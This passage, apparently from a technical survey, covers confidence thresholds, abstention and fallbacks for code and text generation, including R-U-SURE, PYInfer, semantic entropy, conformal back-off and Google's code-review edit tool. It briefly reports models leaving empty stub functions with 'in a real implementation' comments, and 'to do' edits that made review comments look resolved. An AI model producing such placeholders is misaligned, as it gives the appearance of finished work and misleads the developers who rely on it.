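A tool can also show a complete suggestion and highlight the parts that the developer should check. Highlighting every token with a low probability misses errors that follow from an earlier guess. For example, if a model invents a variable name, it may assign that name a probability near 1 each time it reappears.

*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) avoids this by comparing whole completions. The system samples 31 completions from a model and displays the most likely one. It treats all 31 as versions that the developer might want to write, and looks for the markings that would be most useful on average across them.

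In their simplest example of a scoring rule, an unmarked token earns 1 point if the developer keeps it and loses 1 if the developer deletes it. A marked token earns 0.7 or loses 0.3, because checking it takes time but makes an error easier to fix. If $p$ is the probability that the developer will keep the token, the expected scores are

$$\text{unmarked: } 2p - 1, \qquad \text{marked: } p - 0.3.$$

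Marking a token is therefore better when $p$ is below 0.7, and leaving it out would be better when $p$ is below 0.3. The full system also adds a penalty for every place where an edit begins and keeps the marked regions aligned with the structure of the code, so it has to search for a good combination of edits instead of deciding on each token separately.

On 45,000 completion tasks in four programming languages, R-U-SURE predicted which tokens would need editing with an F1 score of 72.1, compared with 64.4 for the best threshold on token probabilities. F1 combines the share of marked tokens that needed editing with the share of needed edits that the system marked. The lead was much smaller on the study's own measure of usefulness, where zero means no markings. R-U-SURE scored 84.4, the best probability threshold scored 83.5, and marking as much as possible scored 81.8. Most of the estimated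 benefit therefore came from marking doubtful code at all, although that conclusion depends on the point values that Johnson and colleagues chose.

The method is also slow. The search takes between one second and one minute per suggestion, and the method must also generate 31 samples. Johnson and colleagues report that they trained a faster model to imitate the method's output with comparable accuracy.

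The R-U-SURE paper also cites a user study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which programmers strongly preferred highlights on predicted edits to highlights based on token probabilities. Highlighting predicted edits also shortened editing time. The predictions came from a model trained on records of people editing solutions to the same problem, so the study shows the value of good highlights rather than of R-U-SURE itself.

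Later work has continued with both forms of fallback. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) estimates the probability that each line will need editing. One of its methods prompts a model to give a number for every line. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) trains a model to choose between completing code and inserting a placeholder. It proves that placeholders reduce expected editing effort when entropy exceeds a threshold, which amounts to Chow's rule applied to editing effort. The trained model learns this threshold from examples and doesn't calculate entropy when it runs. The paper favors placeholders over suggesting nothing because the lack of a suggestion interrupts the developer's work.

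Gaps can also appear without any such rule. In *Decalage* (2026), small models wrote programs from written requirements, and more than a quarter of the functions were stubs, most of them with empty bodies. One model often left comments with phrases like "in a real implementation" in place of the logic. These gaps don't show which parts were hard for the model to predict, and other code can call an empty function as if it were finished.

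### Types: a threshold on 500 choices

Python programmers don't have to declare whether a variable holds text, a whole number or something else. Tools that infer these types can help find bugs, and they can easily fall back on leaving the type out.

In *PYInfer*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to use a variable's name and the surrounding code to choose its type from the 500 most common types. The network gives each type a probability, and the tool can apply a threshold to that probability. They tested this on about 700,000 variables.

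| Threshold | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| 0.7 | 71.9% | 94.1% |
| 0.9 | 57.8% | 97.7% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the tool leaves 42% of variables without a type. This eliminates about 95% of the errors, but the published figures imply that about 58% of the withheld types were right.

The same figures show that the scores were well calibrated. About 58% of types with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 were right, as were 78% of those between 0.7 and 0.8 and 87% of those between 0.8 and 0.9. A developer could therefore apply Chow's rule to the scores directly.

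This result is much better than the one Spiess and colleagues found for generated lines, and the task explains much of the difference. PYInfer chooses one label from a fixed list, so its score doesn't depend on the answer's length, and it doesn't split probability among several ways of writing the same answer. Its training also optimised the probability of the right type, which the threshold relies on.

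The labels are a weakness, however. Cui and colleagues took them from PySonar2, a program that infers types by static analysis, without running the code. They left out the variables PySonar2 couldn't resolve, which are the ones where a second tool would be most useful. On another collection of Python code, PYInfer's accuracy without retraining was only 63%.

One example in the PYInfer paper shows how a confident error can arise. The code extracts the start and end of a range from text, then converts both to numbers. PYInfer labelled the two variables as whole numbers, with scores of 0.92 and 0.94, while they still contained text. Names such as `begin` and `end`, along with the nearby arithmetic, probably made the wrong type look likely. PySonar2 gave no type for either variable.

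### Static analysis first, neural model second

*Typify* (Aman, Asaduzzaman and Wang, 2026) reverses the usual order, in which a model answers and a simpler rule takes over when the model's confidence is low. It first looks for evidence elsewhere in the project, following it through assignments, function calls and files. For example, if the code calls `collect_items(True)`, the function's parameter must accept a true-or-false value.

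Typify gives each inferred type one of three confidence levels, based on the kind of evidence rather than on a model's likelihood. Types inferred from actual use get high confidence. If Typify finds no such evidence, it searches a collection of annotated code for similar contexts, and a match gets medium confidence. A guess based on the variable's name gets low confidence. In the combined system, predictions from the neural model Type4Py replace the low-confidence guesses.

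The table shows the share of types that exactly matched the existing annotation on ManyTypes4Py, a collection of Python projects.

| What the type describes | Typify alone | Type4Py alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 62.7% | 55.2% | 75.0% |
| Function argument | 43.0% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Function result | 38.4% | 33.9% | 48.0% |

The combination beat the better of the two tools by 10 to 14 percentage points in every row, which suggests that the tools fail on different cases. Static analysis has little information to use when no code calls a function, but the function may still resemble code in a neural model's training data. Neural models often miss types that a project defines, but static analysis can trace them. For types that made up less than 0.1% of the annotations, the combined system was right 39% of the time, compared with 20% for Type4Py alone.

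On a second collection, adding Type4Py raised accuracy much more on function arguments (from 49.2% to 65.4%) than on variables (from 18.5% to 19.0%).

The combined system lacks a final fallback because it uses Type4Py's answer for a low-confidence case without checking how likely that answer is. At least a quarter of its types were wrong in every row of the table, so adding a threshold like PYInfer's would be sensible. Aman and colleagues also don't report how often types at each confidence level are right, which a developer would need to know before accepting all the high-confidence ones automatically.

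An advantage of evidence from use is that a person can inspect it. In a companion paper with the same short title, Aman, Aman and colleagues (2026) describe an editor extension that lists the function calls behind each type. All five computer science students who tried it said it helped them understand an unfamiliar program faster. They always worked without the extension first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

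### Neutral and generated names in decompiled code

A decompiler turns machine code back into readable code, often so that security analysts can examine a program whose source they don't have. Compiling a program usually discards its variable names, so the decompiler has to make up new ones. The usual fallback is a neutral name such as `v29`, which lets an analyst follow the variable through the code and makes it obvious that the original name is missing.

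Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names*, give an example from a program that sends network packets. The decompiler wrote `v29` for a variable that the programmer had called `ip_hdr` (the header of an internet packet), and `n` for one originally called `ip_hdrlen` (the length of that header).

An earlier neural method, VarBERT, chose each name from a list learned in training. The list didn't contain `ip_hdrlen`, so VarBERT output `duk_len`, where "duk" refers to an unrelated program. It also output `buffer` for a variable originally named `packet`. In the training data, `buffer` appeared in the same kind of function call more than 500 times and `packet` only 25 times, so `buffer` was the more likely name even though the rest of the function was about network packets.

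GenNm, the system by Xu and colleagues, can build new names from pieces such as "ip", "hdr" and "len". It also receives names from functions that call the code or that it calls. Additional training teaches it to prefer the original name to common but less fitting ones. It chooses the name among the most likely candidates that best fits the names of connected variables. With this information, it recovered both `ip_hdr` and `ip_hdrlen`.

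Most names are much harder to recover. For variables whose original names were absent from the training data, GenNm reached 22.8% precision, compared with 8.5% for VarBERT and 17.3% for the best other method. Some of the remaining names may be helpful, since `header_size` could reasonably replace `ip_hdrlen`. But a decompiler that replaced every neutral name would also introduce many unsuitable names, which would look as authoritative as the good ones.

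*Semantics-Recovering Decompilation through Neural Machine Translation* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes SEAM, a system that leaves variables with neutral names when it runs out of suggested ones. SEAM first translates machine code into a version with neutral names such as `var1` and `var2`. A separate model then suggests a set of names for the function, and SEAM assigns them according to where each name usually occurs. For instance, it gives the name `i` to a variable that counts loop repetitions.

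SEAM uses this fallback when the model suggests too few names, regardless of their likelihood. It can therefore assign an unsuitable name because the model suggested enough candidates, and leave another variable as `var3` because it suggested too few. A natural change would be to set a threshold on how well a name fits its position. In a survey of 42 developers, respondents judged 98% of SEAM's names meaningful, though a meaningful name can still be wrong.

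There is little evidence on whether a misleading name harms an analyst more than a neutral one. *DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate faults. Its criteria penalise uninformative names, such as `v4` where `buffer` would be informative, and names that misdescribe a variable, such as `error_flag` for a total count. A language model compared the decompilers' outputs on each criterion, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of experts. The ratings don't measure how much time an analyst loses to either fault, or how often a wrong name leads to a wrong conclusion about the program.

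In the same study, decompilers based on language models produced code that the judge found easier to understand than the output of commercial tools, but its functional correctness was 52.2% lower. Readable code is therefore not reliably accurate, and a fluent but false name could make an error harder to notice. Until someone measures that effect, a decompiler could show the generated name together with the neutral one, such as `v29_ip_hdr`, so that the analyst can see which part is a guess.

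## Experiments on answers and longer text

The likelihood of a sentence is harder to interpret than the likelihood of a catalogue value, such as a date or a variable type, because an answer in ordinary language has many acceptable forms instead of only a few.

### One meaning, many wordings

Suppose a customer asks the online shop's chatbot whether the cast-iron casserole works on an induction hob. It does, and the model gives these probabilities to three possible replies.

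| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes, it works on induction hobs." | 0.35 |
| "Yes, you can use it on induction." | 0.35 |
| "No, it needs a gas or electric hob." | 0.30 |

For the casserole question, the model gives a total probability of 0.70 to answers that mean yes, but its most likely sentence has a probability of only 0.35. Another customer asks whether a kettle has a filter, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.40. Likelihood ranks the kettle answer far above the casserole answer, even though the model gives the casserole answer's meaning a higher probability. Calibrating the final scores would not change this order.

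Splitting can also change which answer the customer gets. If the two wordings of "yes" had probabilities of 0.30 each and "no" had 0.40, a system that picks the most likely sentence would return "no", although "yes" has a total probability of 0.60.

Longer replies also score lower, even when the extra words are true. Averaging the log-probabilities can hide a doubtful word, as with the casserole's weight.

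Further training can also distort the probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three open models to answer factual questions more accurately. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the mean log-probability often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the two Qwen models, this separation mostly changed little. A possible remedy, described by MIT EECS in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, is to reward models during training for giving calibrated confidence estimates with their answers.

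### The rival scores

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to likelihood. They differ in cost and in how much access to the model they require.

| Score | How the system computes it | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Multiplies the token probabilities, or averages their logarithms | None |
| Semantic entropy | Samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups | Several more answers and comparisons between them |
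| Self-evaluation, or P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true and reads off the probability of "true" | One short call |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number or a phrase such as "almost certain" | A few more tokens, or one short call |
| Probe | Uses a small classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activity | Labelled answers and access to the model's internals |

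Semantic entropy addresses the problem of multiple wordings directly. Farquhar and colleagues presented the best-known version in *Nature* in 2024. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, the system samples $K$ answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges. The share of answers in group $k$ is $p_k$, and the score is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

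A score of zero means all the answers have the same meaning. With the probabilities above, the semantic entropy is 0.61 for the casserole question and 0.67 for the kettle question, so the casserole answer now correctly ranks as less uncertain. Treating the three casserole sentences as separate outcomes would give an entropy of 1.10.

Implementations differ in how they estimate the groups' probabilities. *HalluScan* counts answers, while *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each answer by its likelihood. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) also uses the answers' probabilities, but it groups answers by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of testing whether they imply each other. This method is simpler, but it might put "it works on induction" and "it doesn't work on induction" in the same group because the sentences are similar.

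Scores based on counting a few samples often tie. Five answers can be grouped in only seven ways, from all together to all separate, so the score has seven possible values. Whenever all five answers agree, the score is zero, even if the system weights them by likelihood. A threshold can't separate these cases, so if 3% of them are wrong, no threshold on this score can reach a 1% error rate. Agreement also doesn't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, as happened with the five-sample scores on invoices.

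Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so in the example where "no" had a probability of 0.40 and "yes" had 0.60, it is the same whichever answer the customer receives. The probability of the emitted answer's group, 0.40 for "no", would be a better score for deciding whether to emit that answer.

Self-evaluation also avoids the wording problem, because the model's verdict can be a single token. It works on parts of a longer text too. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) includes a version that asks the model whether a sentence from its own output contains a hallucination. Stated confidence doesn't require token probabilities, so it is the easiest option with providers that don't return them.

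### Is the cheapest score good enough?

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, so a modest improvement in ranking may not justify it. LM-Polygraph, a 2023 software library for comparing uncertainty scores, included the probability of the most likely output as a simple baseline. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue that this baseline has as sound a theoretical basis as entropy.

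Their argument starts by drawing an answer at random from the model's own distribution and assigning it a loss. If the loss is the answer's negative log-probability, the average loss is the entropy, which takes many samples to estimate. If the loss is instead 0 when the answer is the model's most likely output $y^*$ and 1 otherwise, the average loss is

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x),$$

which depends on only one output. Finding the most likely output exactly is impractical, so they approximate it by choosing the most likely token at each step. This shortcut can miss the best output. If the first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, the output has a probability of 0.30, while another first token at 0.4 with a continuation at 0.9 would give 0.36. Their score, G-NLL, is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens. They advise against dividing it by length, because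 the result no longer approximates the probability of the most likely output.

Aichberger and colleagues report that G-NLL matched or beat more expensive methods across models, tasks and ways of measuring correctness. However, their theory counts each wording as a separate outcome, so the casserole answer gets an uncertainty of 0.65, although the model assigns a probability of only 0.30 to the opposite meaning. This matters less for short answers such as names.

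*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) scores a single answer by combining its average and highest token entropy. Across eight question sets and ten models, this score performed better than other single-answer methods that need only token probabilities. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample several answers, which take more compute.

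Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap. They applied several scores to the same answers and withheld the same share with each. On average, 59% of the answers withheld for a low mean log-probability were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld for high semantic entropy. Their likelihood score was the length-averaged version that Aichberger and colleagues advise against, so this doesn't contradict the results for G-NLL.

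Averaging may not always harm the ranking, though. It made almost no difference in one test of the small model Llama-3.2-1B in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), where AUROC was 0.62 for the whole sequence's probability and 0.63 for perplexity, which averages over length. But the calibration error was 0.29 for sequence probability and 0.64 for perplexity, so averaging made the scores much less usable as probabilities.

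The I-CALM study by Zong and colleagues also tested the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but only with Llama-3-8B, because the providers of the other two models in the main comparison didn't supply token probabilities. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. Each method answered 447 of every 1,000 questions. The published error rates imply that about 177 of those answers were right with token probabilities, 192 with stated confidence and 217 with the full I-CALM prompt. If 447 answers had been chosen at random from the token-probability run, about 144 would have been right, so choosing by likelihood helped, but less than the other two methods.

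These results support trying plain likelihood first for short answers. A team with labelled answers can then measure whether semantic entropy or a probe improves the ranking enough to justify the extra work.

### An external threshold or training to abstain

A developer can also train the model to decline questions, so no separate score is needed. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach, using three training methods, with an external threshold.

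- R-Tuning fine-tunes the model on examples in which it declines questions beyond its knowledge.
- TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and normally 0 for abstaining.
- UCPO also uses reinforcement learning but adjusts the rewards during training.

A trained model has one fixed coverage, so for each comparison the researchers set the external threshold to answer the same share of questions. They then separated two ways of reducing selective risk: answering better and choosing better which answers to withhold. If $r_0$ is the original error rate and $c$ the coverage, the selective risk is

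$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The system withholds 30 answers, of which 24 are wrong, and emits the other 70, of which 16 are wrong. Selective risk is 16/70, or 23%. If training also corrects five of the emitted answers without breaking any others, the risk falls to 11/70, or 16%, even though the system withholds answers to the same questions.

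The experiments covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average selective risk. Coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Training method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with a semantic-entropy threshold | Accuracy-trained model with a probe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
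| TruthRL, normal reward | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Only TruthRL beat an external threshold on the original model. Its advantage came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy.

This led Zhang and colleagues to train a model only for accuracy and then apply an external threshold, a method they call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). With a probe, TAPS had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 percentage points better on average. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on which TAPS was 5.1 points better. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse. On this evidence, TAPS is about as good as TruthRL on ordinary models and may be better on reasoning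 models.

The clearer advantage of an external threshold is control over coverage. A shop can change the threshold in seconds, but changing TruthRL's reward requires retraining the model and has little effect on coverage. Under Chow's rule, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Yet in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% with the lowest reward to 46% with the highest, although a higher reward for abstaining should reduce it.

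Any threshold needs to be recalibrated when the model changes. Accuracy training weakened several of Llama's confidence scores, while the probe remained fairly stable because the researchers trained a new one for each version of the model.

An external rule can also stop a model before it finishes. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, train a small probe to estimate, after each token of a model's reasoning, the probability that the final answer will be right. If the fallback is worth 0.3 and a right answer is worth 1, the system stops as soon as the estimate falls below 0.3. This applies Chow's rule at every token and saves the computation needed to finish an attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

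On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3 solved 16%. When the system abandoned 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Stopping early can discard an attempt that would have recovered. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is at least as good as checking at one fixed point if attempts don't recover and the estimates are exact.

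### What drives a model's own abstention

In Moon's experiments, models almost ignored the threshold in the prompt, which raises the question of whether a model's decision to abstain is related to its confidence at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) investigates this question.

In the first test, GPT-4o answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice, with four options and no option to abstain. It got 63.7% right. The probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. That is far higher than most figures for free text, probably in part because the answer was a single digit, so the probability wasn't split among different wordings.

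The researchers then added a fifth option for abstaining, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. The confidence measured in the first round predicted these choices much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, but the transition was gradual. The fitted curve implies that it still answered about 27% of the time at 57% confidence and abstained about 27% of the time at 97%.

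The gradual transition made abstention inefficient. GPT-4o answered 434 questions in the second round and got 134 of them wrong. If the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions, applying a fixed threshold to the first-round probabilities would have produced at most about 85 wrong answers at the same coverage. The prompt may have contributed to the difference, because it warned that some questions might have no right answer, when in fact all of them had one.

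To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B.

1. They recorded its activity on 25 questions where an answer option was much more probable than abstaining, and on 25 where the two were almost equally probable.
2. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction associated with high confidence.
3. They moved the model's activity in that direction, or in the opposite one, while it answered 500 other questions.

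The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, a shift in probability between the answer options and the option to abstain accounted for about two thirds of the effect.

This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence alone. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how probable the abstain option was, so the direction may also encode a general tendency to choose that option. The share of the model's answers that were right also rose only slightly, from 53.7% when it answered 93% of the questions to 59.2% when it answered 33.5%.

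The study also found that stated confidence predicted abstention independently of the token probabilities, though it was worse at predicting whether an answer was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly concludes that log-probabilities mainly follow correctness, while stated confidence mainly follows the model's readiness to commit to an answer. In Gemma 4 31B, lowering the part of the internal signal specific to stated confidence increased abstention. A developer who replaces log-probabilities with stated confidence may therefore be measuring something different, and needs to choose a new threshold.

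### Replacing a claim with a less specific one

If three of the 40 facts in a biography are doubtful, withholding the whole biography makes little sense. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed making the text less specific until it is likely to be true. For example, a model that is unsure of the town could replace "Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky" with the safer claim "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", which is true whenever the original is.

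Their method, conformal back-off, chooses a threshold from labelled examples. For each example, it finds the lowest threshold such that the remaining text contains no false claims at that threshold or any stricter one. It then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and, with 99 examples and a target of 90%, uses the 90th. If future questions resemble the examples, at least 90% of outputs will on average be free of false claims. An empty output counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover how much text remains.

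In their experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to break each answer into claims and score them, then deleted the doubtful claims instead of rewriting them. The share of answers without errors rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on short factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while most of the claims remained.

Later work has addressed two limitations of the original method. Its guarantee is an average over all questions, so it could do well on famous people and badly on obscure ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for different groups of prompts. The original method also judges each claim separately, but deleting one step of a mathematical argument can leave the next without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method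 to reasoning.

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) put the original idea of less specific claims into practice with a four-stage method called Selective Abstraction.

1. The model writes a normal answer.
2. It splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" becomes separate claims about her nationality, profession and date of birth.
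3. It gives each claim a confidence score. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and scores those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does.
4. The model combines the selected claims into a new text.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the model gives these invented scores to versions of the date.

| Version | Confidence |
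|---|---|
| Born on July 24, 1897 | 0.60 |
| Born in July 1897 | 0.75 |
| Born in 1897 | 0.90 |
| Born in the 1890s | 0.97 |

The system keeps the third version, and in the new text Earhart is an American aviator born in 1897. Deleting the claim would have removed the year as well.

To evaluate this, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information a vaguer claim retains. They count how many entities in the Wikidata database fit the claim. If $N$ is the number of people in the database and $n$ the number who fit, the information in a claim about a person is

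$$I = 1 - \frac{\log n}{\log N}.$$

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim retains about 70% of the information. Coverage here is the share of information retained across the whole text, and risk is the share of claims that a checking program couldn't support from Wikipedia.

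The researchers tested five models on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas. Selective Abstraction had a lower AURC than deleting claims for every model on both sets. The average improvement was 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on the questions, and the largest was 35.6%, on biographies written by GPT-5.2. Part of the benefit comes from rewriting claims one at a time, since the ordered series of versions improved AURC by only 7% to 8% over letting the model revise each doubtful claim freely.

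The scores were confidence values stated by the model, so the main results don't show how well likelihood would work. In a separate comparison by Goren and colleagues, stated confidence did better than log-probabilities and P(True). Log-probabilities had been the better guide to correctness for GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers. The problem of multiple wordings could explain this difference, because a claim about someone's career can be worded in many more ways than the answer "2", but the models and tasks also differed.

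The study's examples show two ways the method can go wrong. In a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, about 70% of the original claims were unsupported. A threshold of 75 out of 100 reduced this to 38%, but the text still gave 11 August 1993 as the date of Cukor's death, ten years too late. A threshold of 98 reduced it to 17% but left only 18% of the information. The date had become the true but uninformative statement "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult".

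The second problem arises when claims depend on each other. A text about the Ice Bucket Challenge charity campaign originally said it had raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. The version with a threshold of 90 left out the $115 million and said the campaign generated $2.8 million in the 2010s, which a reader would take for the total. Checking each claim separately can miss this kind of error. However, Goren and colleagues found that the rewriting generally preserved links between claims, and that human and AI judges usually preferred the more cautious texts.

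### Shifting towards the source text

When a model answers from a document, the document itself can serve as a fallback. Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, developed a method for legal texts, where exact wording matters. It has no threshold. At every token, it mixes the model's own probabilities with a second set that favours copying from the source:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{model}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{copy}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-H/\log |V|}.$$

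$H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The system calculates the copying probabilities by looking for places in the source where the model's internal state was similar to its current one, and favouring the tokens that came next there. It also smooths $\lambda$ over recent tokens to prevent sudden changes.

The formula changes the mixture gently. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has a $\lambda$ of 0.94, so copying gets a weight of 6%. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, copying gets 36%. Even at maximum uncertainty, the model's own probabilities keep a weight of 37%.

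Santosh and colleagues tested CoCoLex on five legal data sets, including contracts, financial regulations and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They also tested a version with a fixed copying weight, which shows how much the confidence score contributes. With Mistral-7B, copying with a fixed weight raised an automatic measure of agreement with the reference answer by an average of 8.2 points (out of 100). Letting confidence set the weight added another 1.2 points, so most of the benefit came from copying itself.

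A legal expert also rated answers to 25 questions about human rights judgments. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness to the source averaged 4.44 with CoCoLex and 4.24 with normal generation, a small difference for so few questions. CoCoLex took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long to generate each token.

The experiments supplied the right documents in advance. In a working system, a search might return an outdated statute, and copying from it more faithfully would make the answer worse. Unlike a placeholder, the gradual mixture leaves no visible mark in the text, so a lawyer can't see where the model was uncertain.

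## Deployed tools that threshold the model's own score

Every change to Google's code needs approval from at least one colleague, who can comment on particular lines, for instance to ask the author to check for an empty value. Authors spend about an hour of active work, on average, getting a change through review. In 2023, Google introduced a tool that generates a code edit for each comment and shows the edit only if its probability is above a threshold. The fallback is to show nothing, and the author makes the change by hand, as before.

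### Google's suggested edits: from 70% to 40%

*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team set the threshold. They kept a few months of past reviews out of training and had the model generate an edit for each comment. They compared these edits with the ones the code authors had made, and looked for the probability above which a chosen share of the edits matched. This share is the target precision, so a target of 70% means a selective risk of 30%. The method resembles step 4 of the shop's calibration and carries no statistical guarantee, although chance affects the result less with so many past reviews.

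An edit counted as right only if it matched the author's exactly, so with a target of 50%, more than half of the suggestions may be useful. In manual checks, the team sometimes found the model's edit better than the author's.

The first target was 70%. Early users found this too conservative, so the team lowered it to 50%. The tool then made more suggestions, and neither the share that users accepted nor their thumbs-up ratings fell. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) explains that the team did not go lower at that stage because wrong edits waste developers' time and reduce their trust in the tool.

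The step to 40% came after the tool began showing suggested edits to the reviewer before the author. Some reviewers had disliked having a model interpret their comments for the author, partly because reviews also teach new engineers Google's conventions. In the second version, the reviewer sees the edit while typing the comment and can reject it. An obviously wrong edit is then less likely to reach the author and does less damage, which justifies a lower threshold under Chow's rule.

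The target is an average over all the edits shown, and those just above the threshold are usually right less often than that. If the target is 40% and these edits are right 25% of the time, showing them is still worthwhile if a right edit saves more than three times as much effort as a wrong one wastes. That is plausible for a 20-line rewrite, but less so for a spelling correction the author could make in seconds.

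A single threshold also worked poorly across programming languages, because each language needed a different probability to reach the same precision. Using a separate threshold for each language increased the number of correct edits at the 50% target, though Frömmgen and colleagues don't say by how much.

Frömmgen and colleagues report a recall of over 66% at the 50% precision target and define recall as correct edits divided by all comments. The figure is hard to reconcile with that definition, because if half of the suggested edits are wrong, correct edits can't cover more than half of the comments. The earlier account by Frömmgen and Kharatyan gives 52%, which appears to be coverage, the share of comments that received any suggested edit. If so, about 26% of the past comments (half of 52%) received an exactly matching edit.

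The results from daily use are clearer.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Target precision | 50% | 40% |
| Comments with an edit above the threshold | 34.3% | 49.0% |
| Comments resolved by applying the edit | 4.9% | 7.5% |

Authors applied about 14% of the above-threshold edits in the first version and 15% in the second, so the share did not fall with the lower target. The table can't isolate the threshold's effect, however, because the second version also differed in other ways. Reviewers could reject edits, and authors no longer had to click a button to see them. Cutting the delay before each prediction from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds and speeding up the model also raised the acceptance rate by 18%.

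It also doesn't show how many edits the reviewers endorsed. About 64% of the suggestions went through, but an edit goes through even if the reviewer does nothing.

### Placeholders that passed the threshold

The model sometimes responded to a comment by adding a "to do" note to the code instead of making the change. The model generated this placeholder as its answer, so it was scored like any other edit and could pass the threshold. Programmers often write such notes, which may be why the model assigned them a high likelihood. Users gave them a thumbs-down, and the team added a filter to remove them.

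The dislike is understandable. An analyst can see from a neutral name such as `v29` that something is missing, but the author had already learned from the reviewer's comment what was missing, so the note added no information. It also made the comment look resolved.

Two other filters removed edits regardless of their probability. One rejected edits more than five lines away from the comment, which reduced thumbs-down clicks from 8.5% to 6.7% of the edits that users opened. The other rejected edits that only deleted code. Some of these deletions were right, but the team withheld them anyway to protect users' trust.

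Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks helped the team find such patterns but were a poor measure of quality. Most developers who applied an edit didn't click thumbs-up, and a thumbs-down could mean that either the edit or the reviewer's comment was bad. The team learned more from bug reports, which included the code, the comment and the wrong edit. It also kept a hand-picked set of about 100 test cases. Some were comments the team thought the model couldn't handle, which let the team check that the model's confidence was low on them.

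### AutoCommenter: one threshold per rule

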